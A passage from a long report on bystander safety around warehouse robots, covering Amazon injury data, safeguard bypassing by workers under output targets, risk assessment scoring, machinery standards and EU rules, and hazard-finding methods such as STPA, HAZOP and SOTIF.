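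The injured pickers are not bystanders, because they work with the robots that bring them shelves. The warehouse totals do not separately count any cleaners or visiting contractors who were injured, so the study provides little evidence about how often robots hurt bystanders. It does show that a robot system can be linked to injuries without touching anyone, as with the bear repellent.

### Amazon's figures and its critics

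Amazon rejects the idea that more robots necessarily make its warehouses less safe. It says that between 2019 and 2025 its worldwide rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than first aid, fell by 43%, and its rate of injuries that caused missed work fell by 70%. For its American warehouses, it reports declines of 39% and 79%. These figures do not separate robotic sites from conventional ones.

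In an earlier comparison, Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon's robotics division, wrote that recordable injuries in 2022 were 15% lower at robotic sites than at other sites, and injuries with missed work were 18% lower, according to Retail Brew (2023). The 18% difference is smaller than the 40% that Burtch and colleagues found for 2016 to 2019. The 15% difference does not contradict their finding on non-severe injuries, because total injuries can fall while non-severe ones rise.

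The two American figures for 2019 to 2025, a 39% fall in recordable injuries and a 79% fall in those with missed work, imply that the share of recordable injuries that led to missed work fell by about two-thirds. Injuries may have become milder, or managers may have moved more injured people to light work. The Nation (2024) cites an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, a labour advocacy group, which found 5.1 injuries that led to light duty per 100 Amazon warehouse employees, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Amazon's safety report for that period omitted this rate. The company responded that reporting categories are subjective and that its competitors file under different codes.

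The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, published two analyses, in 2021 and 2022, that found higher injury rates in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its other ones, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Amazon objects that the analyses use old data, from 2017 to 2020, according to iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas*. The coalition also surveyed Amazon workers online in February 2021 and received nearly 1,000 replies. The workers said that robots had sped up the work and greatly increased the risk of injury, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破 100 万台，人类员工数量超 150 万人*. Workers who answer a union survey may be unhappier than most.

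The coalition's newer analysis, from May 2025, put the 2024 serious injury rate at Amazon's American warehouses at nearly double the rate at other warehouses. But it compares Amazon with other firms regardless of which robots each uses, so it does not settle whether robots contributed to the difference.

The news organisation Reveal obtained company records in which serious injuries were more common at robotic sites between 2016 and 2019, according to *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, an article on the coalition's website. Burtch and colleagues found a 40% fall in severe injuries over the same years. The findings may differ because "serious" includes injuries that led to light duty as well as those that led to missed work. Under that definition, serious injuries at the invented warehouse rose from 100 to 107 while severe injuries fell from 60 to 36.

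In December 2024 Amazon agreed with the US Department of Labor to strengthen its protections against physical strain, and OSHA withdrew all but one of its related citations. The settlement did not establish that robots had caused the hazards. There is reasonably good evidence that, up to 2019, robotic warehouses had fewer severe injuries and more minor ones than conventional warehouses. Amazon could show whether this is still true by publishing its rates of missed work and light duty separately for the two kinds of site.

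### Safeguards that cost output

Pressure for output can also lead people to disable working safeguards. Suppose a fenced robot arm jams twelve times a shift. Opening the gate stops the arm, and the full restart takes four minutes each time, or 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A worker who leaves a spare key in the gate switch can reach in and clear each jam in 20 seconds. If her manager looks only at output, she appears to be the best operator on the line.

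The worker who bypassed the switch knows that it no longer works, but a cleaner or the next shift may not, and will trust the gate as before. The switch's performance level is irrelevant while it is bypassed. A safety function at performance level d should fail dangerously no more than once in 114 years on average, but a worker who bypasses it for one eight-hour shift a month disables it for 96 hours every year.

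It is difficult to say how often this happens, because neither source gives a rate that an assessor could apply to another site. Evans told Marketplace that Amazon workers under production quotas were "taking safety shortcuts and getting hurt", but he gave no number. Lee and colleagues counted accidents in which people reached into dangerous places, rather than disabled safeguards.

A site can check its own logs for signs that workers are bypassing the gate. If the control system logged 300 jams last month but only 40 gate openings, somebody has probably been clearing jams with the gate switch defeated or by reaching past the fence. Disciplining that person is unlikely to help for long if the target stays the same and the proper procedure still takes four minutes. Fixing the cause of the jams would remove the reason to bypass the gate and would also raise output.

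### When safety and output go together

Many managers would dispute that output and safety conflict. Collisions damage stock, stop the line and lead to investigations, so a firm that wants high throughput has a reason to prevent them. Sandee (2024), who runs a company that sells warehouse robots, cites a US National Safety Council figure of $38,000 for the average direct cost of a worker injury, and adds indirect costs of up to about $150,000. He has a commercial interest in the argument, but Greenwood, who does not sell robots, also says that firms bear a cost when workers cannot do their jobs.

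The argument is strongest when the same event both endangers people and reduces output, and happens often enough for managers to notice. For example, each time a machine jams, production stops and someone has to approach it. Robots that take over heavy lifting can also improve both safety and output. The 40% fall in severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses came with a faster pace of work, so output can rise while severe injuries fall.

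The financial incentive to prevent injuries fails when injuries are rare and the saving is constant. In the automatic restart example, the fleet gained ten hours of running time per shift, or about 6,000 hours a year. If an hour is worth $20 to the firm (another invented figure), the feature earns $120,000 a year. An injury every four years or so, at the full $188,000 in Sandee's figures, costs about $45,000 a year. The firm would profit from the feature even though it expected more injuries.

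A throughput target also fails to protect people when someone else bears the cost of an injury. An injured contractor's employer may pay for the missed work, and a shift manager with a weekly target may have moved on before a claim arrives. Strains develop slowly and rarely stop the line. The robots associated with the 77% rise in non-severe injuries also made the warehouses more productive, so throughput can rise even as more people are hurt. A manager who relies on throughput to keep people safe will therefore tend to deal with collisions that interrupt work but miss injuries that don't.

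### Questions for whoever sets the target

An auditor should ask both the safety department and the person who set the throughput target these questions, and ask to see the records that support their answers.

- What exactly does the target count? Does a delivery still count in full if the robot damaged the goods or made someone jump aside?
- What does the planning software know about where people are, and how does its plan change when someone is there?
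- Which stage of the work limits output? If it is not the robots, why do they need to go faster?
- Who has changed a speed, a restart setting or a protective field since the risk assessment, and did anyone measure the stopping distance again?
- How many items an hour must a person handle in the busiest week of the year, and what evidence shows that a body can keep this up?
- Do the injury figures include light duty, first aid, contractors and visitors, or only employees who missed work?
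- How many stoppages did the system log last month, and how often did someone use the proper procedure to clear them?
- What happens to the pay or standing of a worker whose line stops because she followed that procedure?
- Who has the authority to lower the target for safety reasons, and when did that person last do so?

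## Assessing the hazards that can be foreseen

Once a firm knows what its throughput target rewards, it has to work out how the robots could hurt people while meeting that target, usually through a risk assessment. ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety, gives the general method. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, makes nearly the same steps compulsory for manufacturers. They must define the limits of the machine, identify its hazards, estimate each risk, decide whether it needs reducing, and reduce it by measures taken in a fixed order. They then repeat the steps, because a new safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, a robot's constant warning beeps can drown out a forklift's horn.

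### Limits, tasks and people

An assessor starts by writing down where and when the robot may operate, on what kind of floor, what it may carry and how fast it may move. The rest of the assessment is valid only within these limits, so an assessment that assumes dry concrete does not cover a night when the floor is wet from scrubbing.

The next step is to list every task in the robot's life. Besides using it to carry pallets, people unpack it, drive it round to map the building, charge it, free it when it is stuck, clean it, repair it and scrap it. These other tasks probably deserve at least as much attention, since many victims in recorded accidents were clearing jams or doing maintenance.

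The assessor then lists the people who could be near the robot. The Machinery Regulation distinguishes operators, who install, run, clean, repair or move the machine, from exposed persons, meaning anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone. A bystander is an exposed person who is not an operator, so an assessor who lists only the people with a job to do on the robot will miss every bystander. The assessor can work out who the bystanders are and when they are likely to be nearby from other sources, such as the cleaning rota, the visitors' book, the contracts for yearly inspections, the delivery schedule and the canteen's opening hours.

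Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues (2025), in *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, assessed a small autonomous robot for a building site in Montreal. They gathered information with a questionnaire, interviews and site visits, and used photographs and videos to look for hazards. Their suggestions for reducing risk include keeping office staff off the site, which protects bystanders by separating them from the robot.

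Once both lists are complete, the assessor can pair each task with each group of people and ask how someone might get hurt. Eight tasks and seven groups make 56 pairs, many of which will take only a minute. If the assessor finds no hazard for a pair, they should still record the reason, such as "no visitors in the charging room, because the door is locked", so that someone can check it a year later.

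### One crossing, scored before and after

Suppose an autonomous mobile robot carries pallets across an aisle that staff use to walk to the canteen. Racking hides the robot from them until it is about two metres away. The hazard is that it hits someone who steps out from behind the racking. The site, scale and scores in this example are invented, but assessors commonly use the same four factors.

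- Severity runs from 1 (a bruise) to 4 (death).
- Exposure runs from 1 (someone crosses less than once a week) to 5 (more than 250 crossings a day). A score of 3 means up to 25 a day.
- Probability, the chance that the robot comes dangerously close when someone is there, runs from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).
- Avoidability runs from 1 (people can usually get clear) to 5 (they hardly ever can).

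The firm combines them like this:

risk = severity × (exposure + probability + avoidability)

The result lies between 3 and 60. The firm has decided that it will not accept a risk of 20 or more.

On a Tuesday morning visit, the assessor sees few people and estimates 20 crossings a day, so exposure scores 3. A loaded robot at full speed could kill someone (4), the racking makes a close approach likely (4), and nobody would have time to get out of the way (5). The risk without any measures is 4 × (3 + 4 + 5) = 48.

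The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the assessor to reduce a foreseen risk first through safe design, then through protective measures such as guards and sensors, and only then by informing users about the risks that remain. The measures come in this order because a design change works without anyone's attention, a sensor works as long as it functions and detects the person, and a warning works only on someone who has received it and remembers it.

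For the design step, the integrator moves the crossing to a place with a clear view and chooses a lighter robot whose motors cannot drive it faster than a slow walk. This robot could still crush a foot, but it is much less likely to kill, and most people can step out of its way. The firm may need a second robot to move the same number of pallets. Next, the integrator adds a scanner that stops the robot when someone enters its protective field. The scanner lowers the probability of harm but not the severity, because a robot that fails to stop hits just as hard. Finally, the integrator adds floor markings and a flashing light. The assessor gives these no credit in the score because a visitor may not know what they mean.

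| Stage | Severity | Probability | Avoidability | Risk at 20 crossings a day (exposure 3) | Risk at 600 crossings a day (exposure 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 4 | 4 | 5 | 48 | 56 |
| Clear view, light and slow robot | 3 | 3 | 1 | 21 | 27 |
| Scanner added | 3 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 21 |
| Markings and light added | 3 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 21 |

At the assessor's estimate of 20 crossings a day, the residual risk is 15 and the firm accepts it. But 150 people work in the building, and each walks through the aisle four times a day, mostly at breaks that the Tuesday visit missed, which makes 600 crossings. With this one correction the residual risk is 21, and under its own rule the firm may not run the robots there. More floor markings would not help. Either routing the robots round the other side of the racking or opening a second canteen door would remove the crossing altogether. Programming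 the robots to stay away at break times would be less reliable, because the schedule would be in the task software, where a later update could undo it.

The last step is to record the remaining risk. For this crossing, the record should include the score of 15 or 21, what could still go wrong (for instance, a person's foot could be below the scanner's field), who needs to know, and the observation behind each score. "Exposure 3, from one visit on a Tuesday at ten" is much more useful to the next assessor than "Exposure 3" alone, because it shows what to check.

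### What the scores hide

The number of crossings in the example rose thirtyfold, but the residual score rose by only 40%. Suppose one crossing in ten million ends with the robot hitting someone. At 20 crossings a day and 250 working days a year, the firm should expect one such accident in 2,000 years. At 600 crossings a day, it should expect one in about 67 years. A company with thirty locations that each have 600 crossings a day should expect one roughly every two years.

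The scores are ranks. A severity of 4 is not twice as bad as a severity of 2, so multiplying and adding the scores sorts the hazards roughly but does not measure the amount of risk. The limit of 20 is also a choice. If the firm had set it at 25, the crossing would have passed at either estimate.

The final scores in a risk assessment can depend a good deal on judgement. In one published assessment, Belzile and colleagues scored 20 hazards of their robot on the same four factors, and the worst had an index of 6. A collision with a worker had an index of 5 before protective measures and 1 after them, and all but two of the other hazards also fell to 1. The measures against collision were obstacle sensors and a safe distance from workers, which make a collision less likely. The severity grade fell too, although these measures make a collision less severe only if the robot has already begun to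 slow down. Experts in the field validated the framework, but the final scores are still estimates of what the measures will achieve, and the team recommended trying out the measures with the robot on site.

An assessor can guard against this by scoring each hazard again with the worst plausible exposure. If the answer changes, it is worth spending a week counting people, or choosing a measure that works however many people there are.

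### Which rules apply to whom

Most of the rules are voluntary standards, though following one can help a firm show that it has obeyed the law. The rules are divided mainly by type of machine and by who does the work.

| Rule | What it covers | Whose work it governs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | The general method for all machinery | Anyone who designs a machine |
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | An industrial robot arm on its own | Manufacturer |
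| ISO 10218-2:2025 | The arm with its tool, task and safeguards | Whoever does the integration |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Mainly the manufacturer |
| R15.08, Parts 1 to 3 | Industrial mobile robots (American) | Manufacturer, integrator and user, in that order |
| General duty clause | Recognised serious hazards in American workplaces | Employer |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold or first used in the EU | Manufacturer, including a firm that builds for its own use |

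The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed how designers determine the required reliability of each safety function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the international robotics committee, the older edition required performance level d for almost every function. The new Part 2 lists each function with a default level. An emergency stop needs level c, while the protective stop triggered by a scanner or gate needs level d. A designer may depart from a default only after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard can have lower requirements, usually level b.

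Nelson Shea, who chaired the ISO working group and works for a robot manufacturer, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with just a few in 2011. She says most of the changes make explicit what careful readers of the old edition could already infer. She also warns employers who buy equipment and put it together themselves that Part 2 applies to them, because its requirements cover integration, whoever does it. In May 2025 she expected the American version, R15.06, to follow later that year.

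On 7 September 2026 the EU cited both parts in its Official Journal. IBF Solutions explains that a manufacturer that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. However, the citation is under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. A manufacturer that plans to sell a robot after that date should check whether the EU has also cited the standard under the Regulation.

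ISO 10218 is of limited use for a mobile robot. Part 1 excludes the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform or driverless truck. It also excludes underground use and loads that are dangerous by nature, such as acids or molten metal. A firm that buys an arm on wheels for a mine or a chemical store therefore has to assess those hazards by other means, even if the arm fully complies with the standard.

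R15.08 is the main series of standards for mobile robots in the United States. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes Part 1 as rules for manufacturers, who must document the operating environment in which the robot's risk is acceptable. Part 2 covers integrating robots and fleets at a particular site, and Part 3, new in 2026, covers the user's responsibilities. Part 1 is intended mainly for workplaces where the people interacting with the robots have been trained to do so safely. Many bystanders have not had this training, so an integrator cannot assume that a compliant robot is safe around them.

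Regardless of any robot standard, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act also requires American employers to keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause their employees death or serious physical harm. This duty is limited to recognised hazards, much as the manufacturer's is limited to foreseeable ones. The clause protects only employees, so other laws would have to protect a visitor or a driver's child in the loading bay.

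### Europe's rules for robots that move and learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is the first of these rules to deal at length with machines that choose their own movements. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or sensors around its edge, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. It must have both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. The manufacturer must consider the risks of the area where the machine will travel, and specify the intended travel, working areas and danger zones in the instructions. A steering failure must not make the machine unsafe.

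The Machinery Regulation also provides for a human supervisor. CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, explains that a robot with a supervisory function must send the supervisor information and alerts, and that the supervisor can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position.

Manufacturers must reduce the strain on operators as far as possible, and one of the principles they must consider is "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". They would at least have to consider this principle for a picking station where robots set the pace, but it covers only operators, not bystanders.

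Some robots have software that continues to learn after they leave the factory, which changes how they behave. The legal term is "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers of such machines must assess the hazards that may later arise from the intended evolution of this behaviour, provided they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. If a warehouse robot is meant to learn faster routes, for example, its manufacturer has to consider what happens when it learns to turn corners more tightly. The duty does not cover hazards from changes that nobody intended.

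Other requirements apply whether or not anyone foresaw the change. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the records must be kept for a year.

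The strictest procedure, which involves an independent assessment body, covers self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. This could include a learned person-detector that stops the robot, but generally not a learned route planner if a separate safety function stops the robot. The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so manufacturers can dispute whether the term covers software that learned during development but no longer changes in use.

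These rules apply from 20 January 2027. Until July 2026, manufacturers also expected to deal directly with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which places extra duties on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, left only a few of the Act's articles applying directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write the relevant high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. High-risk AI in other regulated products has the same new date, so machinery does not fall behind. But for about eighteen months, only the Machinery Regulation's own provisions on self-evolving machines will be in force.

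EUROGIP, a French body that follows European rules on occupational risks, concludes that the change will in principle spare manufacturers a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. *AI Omnibus deal*, from the digital-rights network EDRi, lists the change among the deal's weaknesses because it steers AI in machinery towards one industry's rules and away from the general ones. Whether people near robots lose any protection depends on how fully the Commission carries the AI Act's requirements over into the machinery rules.

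The omnibus also redefined "safety component", a term that helps to determine which AI systems are high-risk. Its introductory text excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, but the definition itself still includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise describes the exemption as one for AI that optimises performance and whose failure poses no risk to health or safety. A firm that wants to use the exemption for software that plans a fleet's routes for throughput should therefore be able to show that a bad plan cannot hurt anyone, which takes a risk assessment.

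### Where "reasonably foreseeable" ends

A manufacturer has to consider misuse as well as proper use, but only misuse that is reasonably foreseeable. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines such misuse as use that the instructions do not intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". This limit is sensible because people might misuse a machine in endless ways, and a manufacturer that had to consider them all could never finish an assessment.

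The forklift accident in Washington State was foreseeable, because anyone who has worked in a warehouse can predict that a person in a hurry will skip the emergency stop. The yearly bolt check in the invented warehouse was foreseeable to the employer that ordered it but not to the manufacturer. The trailing film is harder to classify. The manufacturer could argue that nobody had reported such a case, but loose film is common in warehouses, and an engineer who spent a day in one would probably see some.

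Firms can be too quick to call behaviour unpredictable. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, describe an accident at a chess tournament in Moscow, where a robot arm broke the finger of a seven-year-old opponent. They attribute it to reported failures in integration and risk assessment, and add that the system was not designed for the child's unpredictable behaviour. It is hard to accept that the behaviour was unpredictable, since children can be expected to reach across a chessboard at the wrong moment, and whoever set up the game knew that children would play.

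The definition of misuse fits bystanders poorly, because misuse is a kind of use and a person walking past is not using the machine. Bystanders are instead covered as exposed persons, whom the manufacturer has to protect when the machine works under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in "foreseeable abnormal situations". An assessor who considers only how operators might disobey the instructions could overlook bystanders such as cleaners.

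What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience, as it did for bear repellent after the accident in Haslet. Manufacturers must warn users about misuses that "experience has shown might occur", so any accident report or customer complaint can add to the list. A firm that never asks its customers what has gone wrong will know of fewer misuses, but that is not necessarily a defence, because the test is what the firm could reasonably have foreseen rather than what it knew.

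The manufacturer has no duty to look for hazards beyond the limit, and so no duty to design against them. The integrator or the employer may identify these hazards instead. If neither does, the hazards will not be recorded or included in any risk score.

### Known hazards that pass to the employer

Even a hazard on the list may be passed on to the site with little more than a warning. The Danish manufacturer Mobile Industrial Robots makes the MiR250, a low robot that carries loads around factories and warehouses. An online copy of the robot's manual includes a page of warnings, *General safety precautions*, several of which concern people who may have nothing to do with the robot.

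The robot may drive over people's feet, because its protective fields do not account for them. The manufacturer's remedy is to tell everyone about the fields and have them wear safety shoes in the area. The robot may also drive into a ladder or scaffold with a person on it, and the remedy is to keep ladders and scaffolds out of the area where the robot works. The protective fields are muted when the robot docks, so it could hit someone standing beside it. The site should mark the docking area with tape or something similar and instruct people to stay out while the robot is docking.

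All three remedies come from the last step in the order of measures. They work well for a trained employee in steel-capped boots, although the boots only limit the injury if the robot runs over a foot. A visitor in ordinary shoes has only the instruction, which staff may forget to give. An electrician who comes to replace a lamp above the aisle may not know that ladders are banned there.

The manufacturer may have good reasons for stopping there. A robot has to come very close to a dock, and a scanner that stopped it for every nearby object would also stop it for the dock. The manufacturer is also right to publish the hazards, as the law requires. An outsider cannot tell from the manual alone whether the engineers first tried to design these hazards out, but a buyer can ask them.

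The robot cannot reliably detect staircases, open pits, glass walls, or obstacles above or below the height of its scanners. Because these hazards call for more than instructions, the manufacturer tells sites on the same page to install physical barriers or objects that the safety system can detect. It warns them not to rely on forbidden zones, the areas marked as off limits on the robot's map, because these are not safety-rated. A robot that has lost track of its position can drive into one. An integrator who has not read this warning might well list a forbidden zone as the protection for a staircase.

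A separate page, Mobile Industrial Robots' *Residual risks*, lists five risks: standing in the robot's path, touching it while it moves, getting caught between the robot and its load, a load set down in the wrong place, and access by unauthorised users. It omits the three warnings that matter most to bystanders, about feet, ladders and muted fields, although these are residual risks in the ordinary sense of the term. An assessor who reads only this page will miss them. The page also tells integrators to identify all hazards specific to their installation, which makes them responsible for the unlisted hazards as well as the listed ones.

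An American employer can hardly claim that a hazard described in the manual was not recognised. In Europe, manufacturers' position on docking may become harder to defend. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a mobile robot's automatic charging system to be designed to prevent hazards that include hitting a person on the way to the charging station, and tape on the floor is not a design measure. The EU can also move a whole category of machinery to the strictest assessment procedure if similar serious accidents keep occurring because of residual risks that manufacturers left to training or protective equipment.

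An integrator can use such a manual by copying every warning into the site's own assessment, listing the groups of people each warning affects, and checking whether each group will receive the instruction. For the MiR250's ladder warning, that means finding out who brings ladders into the building. If they include contractors who come twice a year, a rule is not enough, and the site needs a stronger measure, such as a work permit that keeps the robots switched off until the ladder has gone.

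### The case for the method, and its critics

The strongest argument for risk assessment is that somebody often knows of a danger before it hurts anyone, as in the forklift, haul truck and bear repellent accidents. A procedure that collects such knowledge, requires someone to respond to it and records the reason for the response can prevent accidents of this kind. It also puts design changes ahead of warnings, which a hurried manager might not do. Assessment can also be done early, in simulation. Hamrikova and colleagues point out that changing a simulated workplace costs far less than rebuilding a real one.

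Nelson Shea argues that explicit requirements let people compare manufacturers from the same baseline. With a shared standard, a buyer who receives two assessments for the same aisle can ask why only one includes ladders.

The critics accept most of this but doubt that the list can be complete. Hamrikova and colleagues quote ISO 10218-2 itself as stating that "it is not possible to provide an exhaustive list of all significant hazards", because robots do such varied work. They also cite research which found that the standard procedures depend mainly on expert judgement, aided by brainstorming and checklists. This is a weakness where robots and people share a space, since there is little experience to draw on and human behaviour is hard to predict. This reliance on judgement may also partly explain why the three Korean assessments that Lee and colleagues examined differed so much in length,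 although the workplaces differed too.

The assessor also often works for the firm that wants to sell or run the robot, which can distort the assessment even if the assessor is honest. In the canteen example, whether the robot could run depended on a single estimate, and an assessor under pressure to finish would have had no reason to come back at lunchtime.

The EU's Machinery Regulation makes some allowance for doubt about risk assessments. If a type of machinery carries a serious risk and the existing methods for assessing it are uncertain, the European Commission can add it to the list of machinery subject to the strictest procedure, which requires an outside assessor. The assessor makes it harder to bias a risk score, but works from the same kind of hazard list as the manufacturer.

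Hamrikova and colleagues propose a more systematic method, in which the assessor breaks the work into small steps and considers how each could deviate from the plan. Their demonstration on a simulated assembly station showed that an assessor could follow the procedure, but not that it would reveal hazards in a working factory that an ordinary assessment would miss.

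## Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

Nobody can look for a specific hazard they have never thought of. In *Emergent Risks to Workplace Safety*, a study for the Dutch government on collaborative robots, Jansen, van der Beek and colleagues (2018) concede that "no design can ever foresee everything". An assessor who has finished the ordinary list of hazards might conclude that they can only wait for accidents.

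But people can search for hazards without knowing what they will find. In the invented warehouse, the assessor could have found the hazard without picturing a contractor checking bolts, by asking what happens if part of a person is below the scanner's field and then asking the maintenance planner who ever gets that low. There are far fewer kinds of question than kinds of accident, so an assessor can work through the questions in order. The questions can cover the ways a command or a quantity can go wrong, the assumptions behind each protection, and the situations that nobody has examined yet.

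### When is each command unsafe?

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, examines the commands that software and people give. Older methods mostly look for parts that could break. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA also looks for unsafe interactions between parts that are working correctly. The forklift accident in Washington State, in which the forks came down on the dock coordinator, could have happened without any part breaking.

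The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system, for example "the forklift or its forks move while someone is within their reach". The analyst then draws the control loops, each with a controller, the commands it gives, the thing it controls and the feedback it receives. The controller chooses its commands from an internal picture of the situation, which may be wrong.

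In the simplest diagram of the driverless forklift, its software sends commands to the wheels and forks, and its sensors report whether the path is clear. The dock coordinator is also a controller because he can press the emergency stop. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to two of the forklift's commands.

| Command | Withheld | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Held too long or cut short |
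|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume the task | The forklift goes on blocking a fire exit | Someone is under the raised forks | The person who removed the obstruction has not yet stepped away | Does not apply, because the command is a single signal |
| Lower the forks | The forklift turns a corner with a high load and tips over | Someone is under the forks | The load comes down before it is over the rack | The forks keep pressing after they meet something |

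A proper entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the circumstances and the hazard. One usable entry is "The software resumes the task while someone is under the raised forks". An entry such as "The software resumes the task and crushes someone" is inadequate because it gives the result without the circumstances that the designer has to prevent. An entry must also describe the actual circumstances, because writing that the software "wrongly believes the path is clear" assumes one cause and may hide others.

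Leveson and Thomas require an unsafe command to stay on the list even if a safeguard exists, because STPA assumes the worst case. The entry about the raised forks therefore stays, even though the manual instructed workers to press the emergency stop before removing anything. The forklift in the accident also had signs warning workers not to stand beneath the forks, according to Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018).

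Reversing the entry gives a first requirement, that the software must not resume the task while anyone is under the forks. Nobody can build this yet, because the software has no way to detect whether someone is there. The last step is therefore to ask why the software might give the command anyway, and why the forks might move without it.

- The feedback may not exist. The coordinator was probably outside the area that the sensors covered.
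- The software may misread correct feedback by treating a clear path as proof that the person has gone.
- The worker may not press the emergency stop, because the forklift is already standing still.
- The software may hold the forks correctly while a leaking valve lets them sink.

Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, has a longer checklist of causes, which includes conflicting commands, missing communication between controllers and changes over time.

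These causes lead to a requirement that engineers can build and test: *after stopping for an obstruction, the forklift must keep its wheels and forks still until a person restarts it from a place where they can see under the forks and the forks cannot reach them.* Because of the leaking valve, the forklift must also have a mechanical support that holds the forks up.

The same four questions then apply to the new restart command. A colleague might press the button while the coordinator is still kneeling on the far side, so a single button placed where that side is hard to see is not enough. Requiring the command also loses the running time that the automatic restart was meant to save. A designer could try to require it only when the forks are raised, but would then have to show that a forklift driving off with lowered forks cannot hurt someone reaching in beside a wheel.

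This analysis benefits from hindsight. A team that did not know how the coordinator died might have written "someone is in front of the forklift" and stopped there. The method makes the team ask when resuming is unsafe, but the team still has to think of the space under the forks.

The diagram can also include controllers above the individual machine. *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios* (Berger, Buysse and colleagues, 2025) analysed three factory scenarios in which autonomous mobile robots worked with and without a human operator nearby. It concluded that the fleet controller's choice of routes and its operating rules can add significantly to the safety provided by each robot's design. In the haul truck collision, such a diagram would have shown an arrow for the new route from the control room to the truck, but no arrow for passing that information to the driver of the water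 cart.

### What if a quantity is different?

Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control diagram does not usually show physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. An STPA analysis could easily miss the bear repellent accident, because the can neither gave nor received commands.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured form of team brainstorming that dates from the 1960s. The team describes what should happen in one step of the work, lists the quantities involved, and combines each quantity with guide words such as "more", "less", "reversed" and "elsewhere". For each combination that makes sense, the team asks what could cause the change, who could get hurt and what would prevent it. Hamrikova and colleagues' method uses a similar idea, looking for deviations in each small step.

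For the step "the robot carries a wrapped pallet along the aisle and stops for people", a team might produce rows like these.

| Quantity | Guide word | What it could mean | Possible injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the load | More | Loose film trails from the pallet | The film pulls a cart into someone |
| Grip of the floor | Less | The floor is wet | The robot brakes but slides into a cleaner |
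| Height of a person in the aisle | Less | Someone is lying down | The robot drives over a hand |
| Direction of travel | Reversed | The robot backs out of a blocked aisle | It hits someone its scanner does not cover |
| Position of the stock | Elsewhere | A spray can is lying on the floor | The robot bursts it and people breathe in the contents |

Three of these rows describe the injuries in the invented warehouse, and the last is close to what happened in Haslet. A team considering "more width" might think of a badly stacked box before film, but either answer could lead them to limit how hard the robot can pull.

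A team that applies six guide words to eight quantities at each of ten steps has 480 questions to answer. At three minutes each, these take 24 hours, or 120 person-hours for a team of five. The team can skip meaningless combinations, but tired people may also skip unusual ones that matter.

HAZOP usually considers one change at a time, but the film injury required both a trailing film and a cart parked within its reach. The 480 single changes form about 115,000 pairs, too many to discuss. A good chair will pick a few pairs of changes that tend to occur together, such as a wet floor and a cleaner. The study also covers only the quantities on its list, so if floor grip is left out, nobody will ask what happens when there is less of it.

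### Harm from a machine that works as designed

The car industry has a standard for injuries that occur without a fault. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), which engineers often call SOTIF, covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification or by a system that cannot perform well enough. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults.

The weakness usually needs a triggering condition before it can hurt anyone. ISO's draft of the standard (2021) gives the example of a user who opens a door and unintentionally blocks a sensor's view. The sensor still works, but the vehicle can no longer detect what it needs to. In the invented warehouse, the weakness was a scanner that could not detect anything below 20 centimetres, and the trigger was a contractor lying down.

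ISO 21448 sorts situations into four groups.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The robot stops for a person standing in the aisle | The robot cannot detect a hand on the floor, and somebody has recorded this |
| **Unknown** | The robot would cope with a situation that nobody has considered | Film can snag a cart, and nobody has thought of it |

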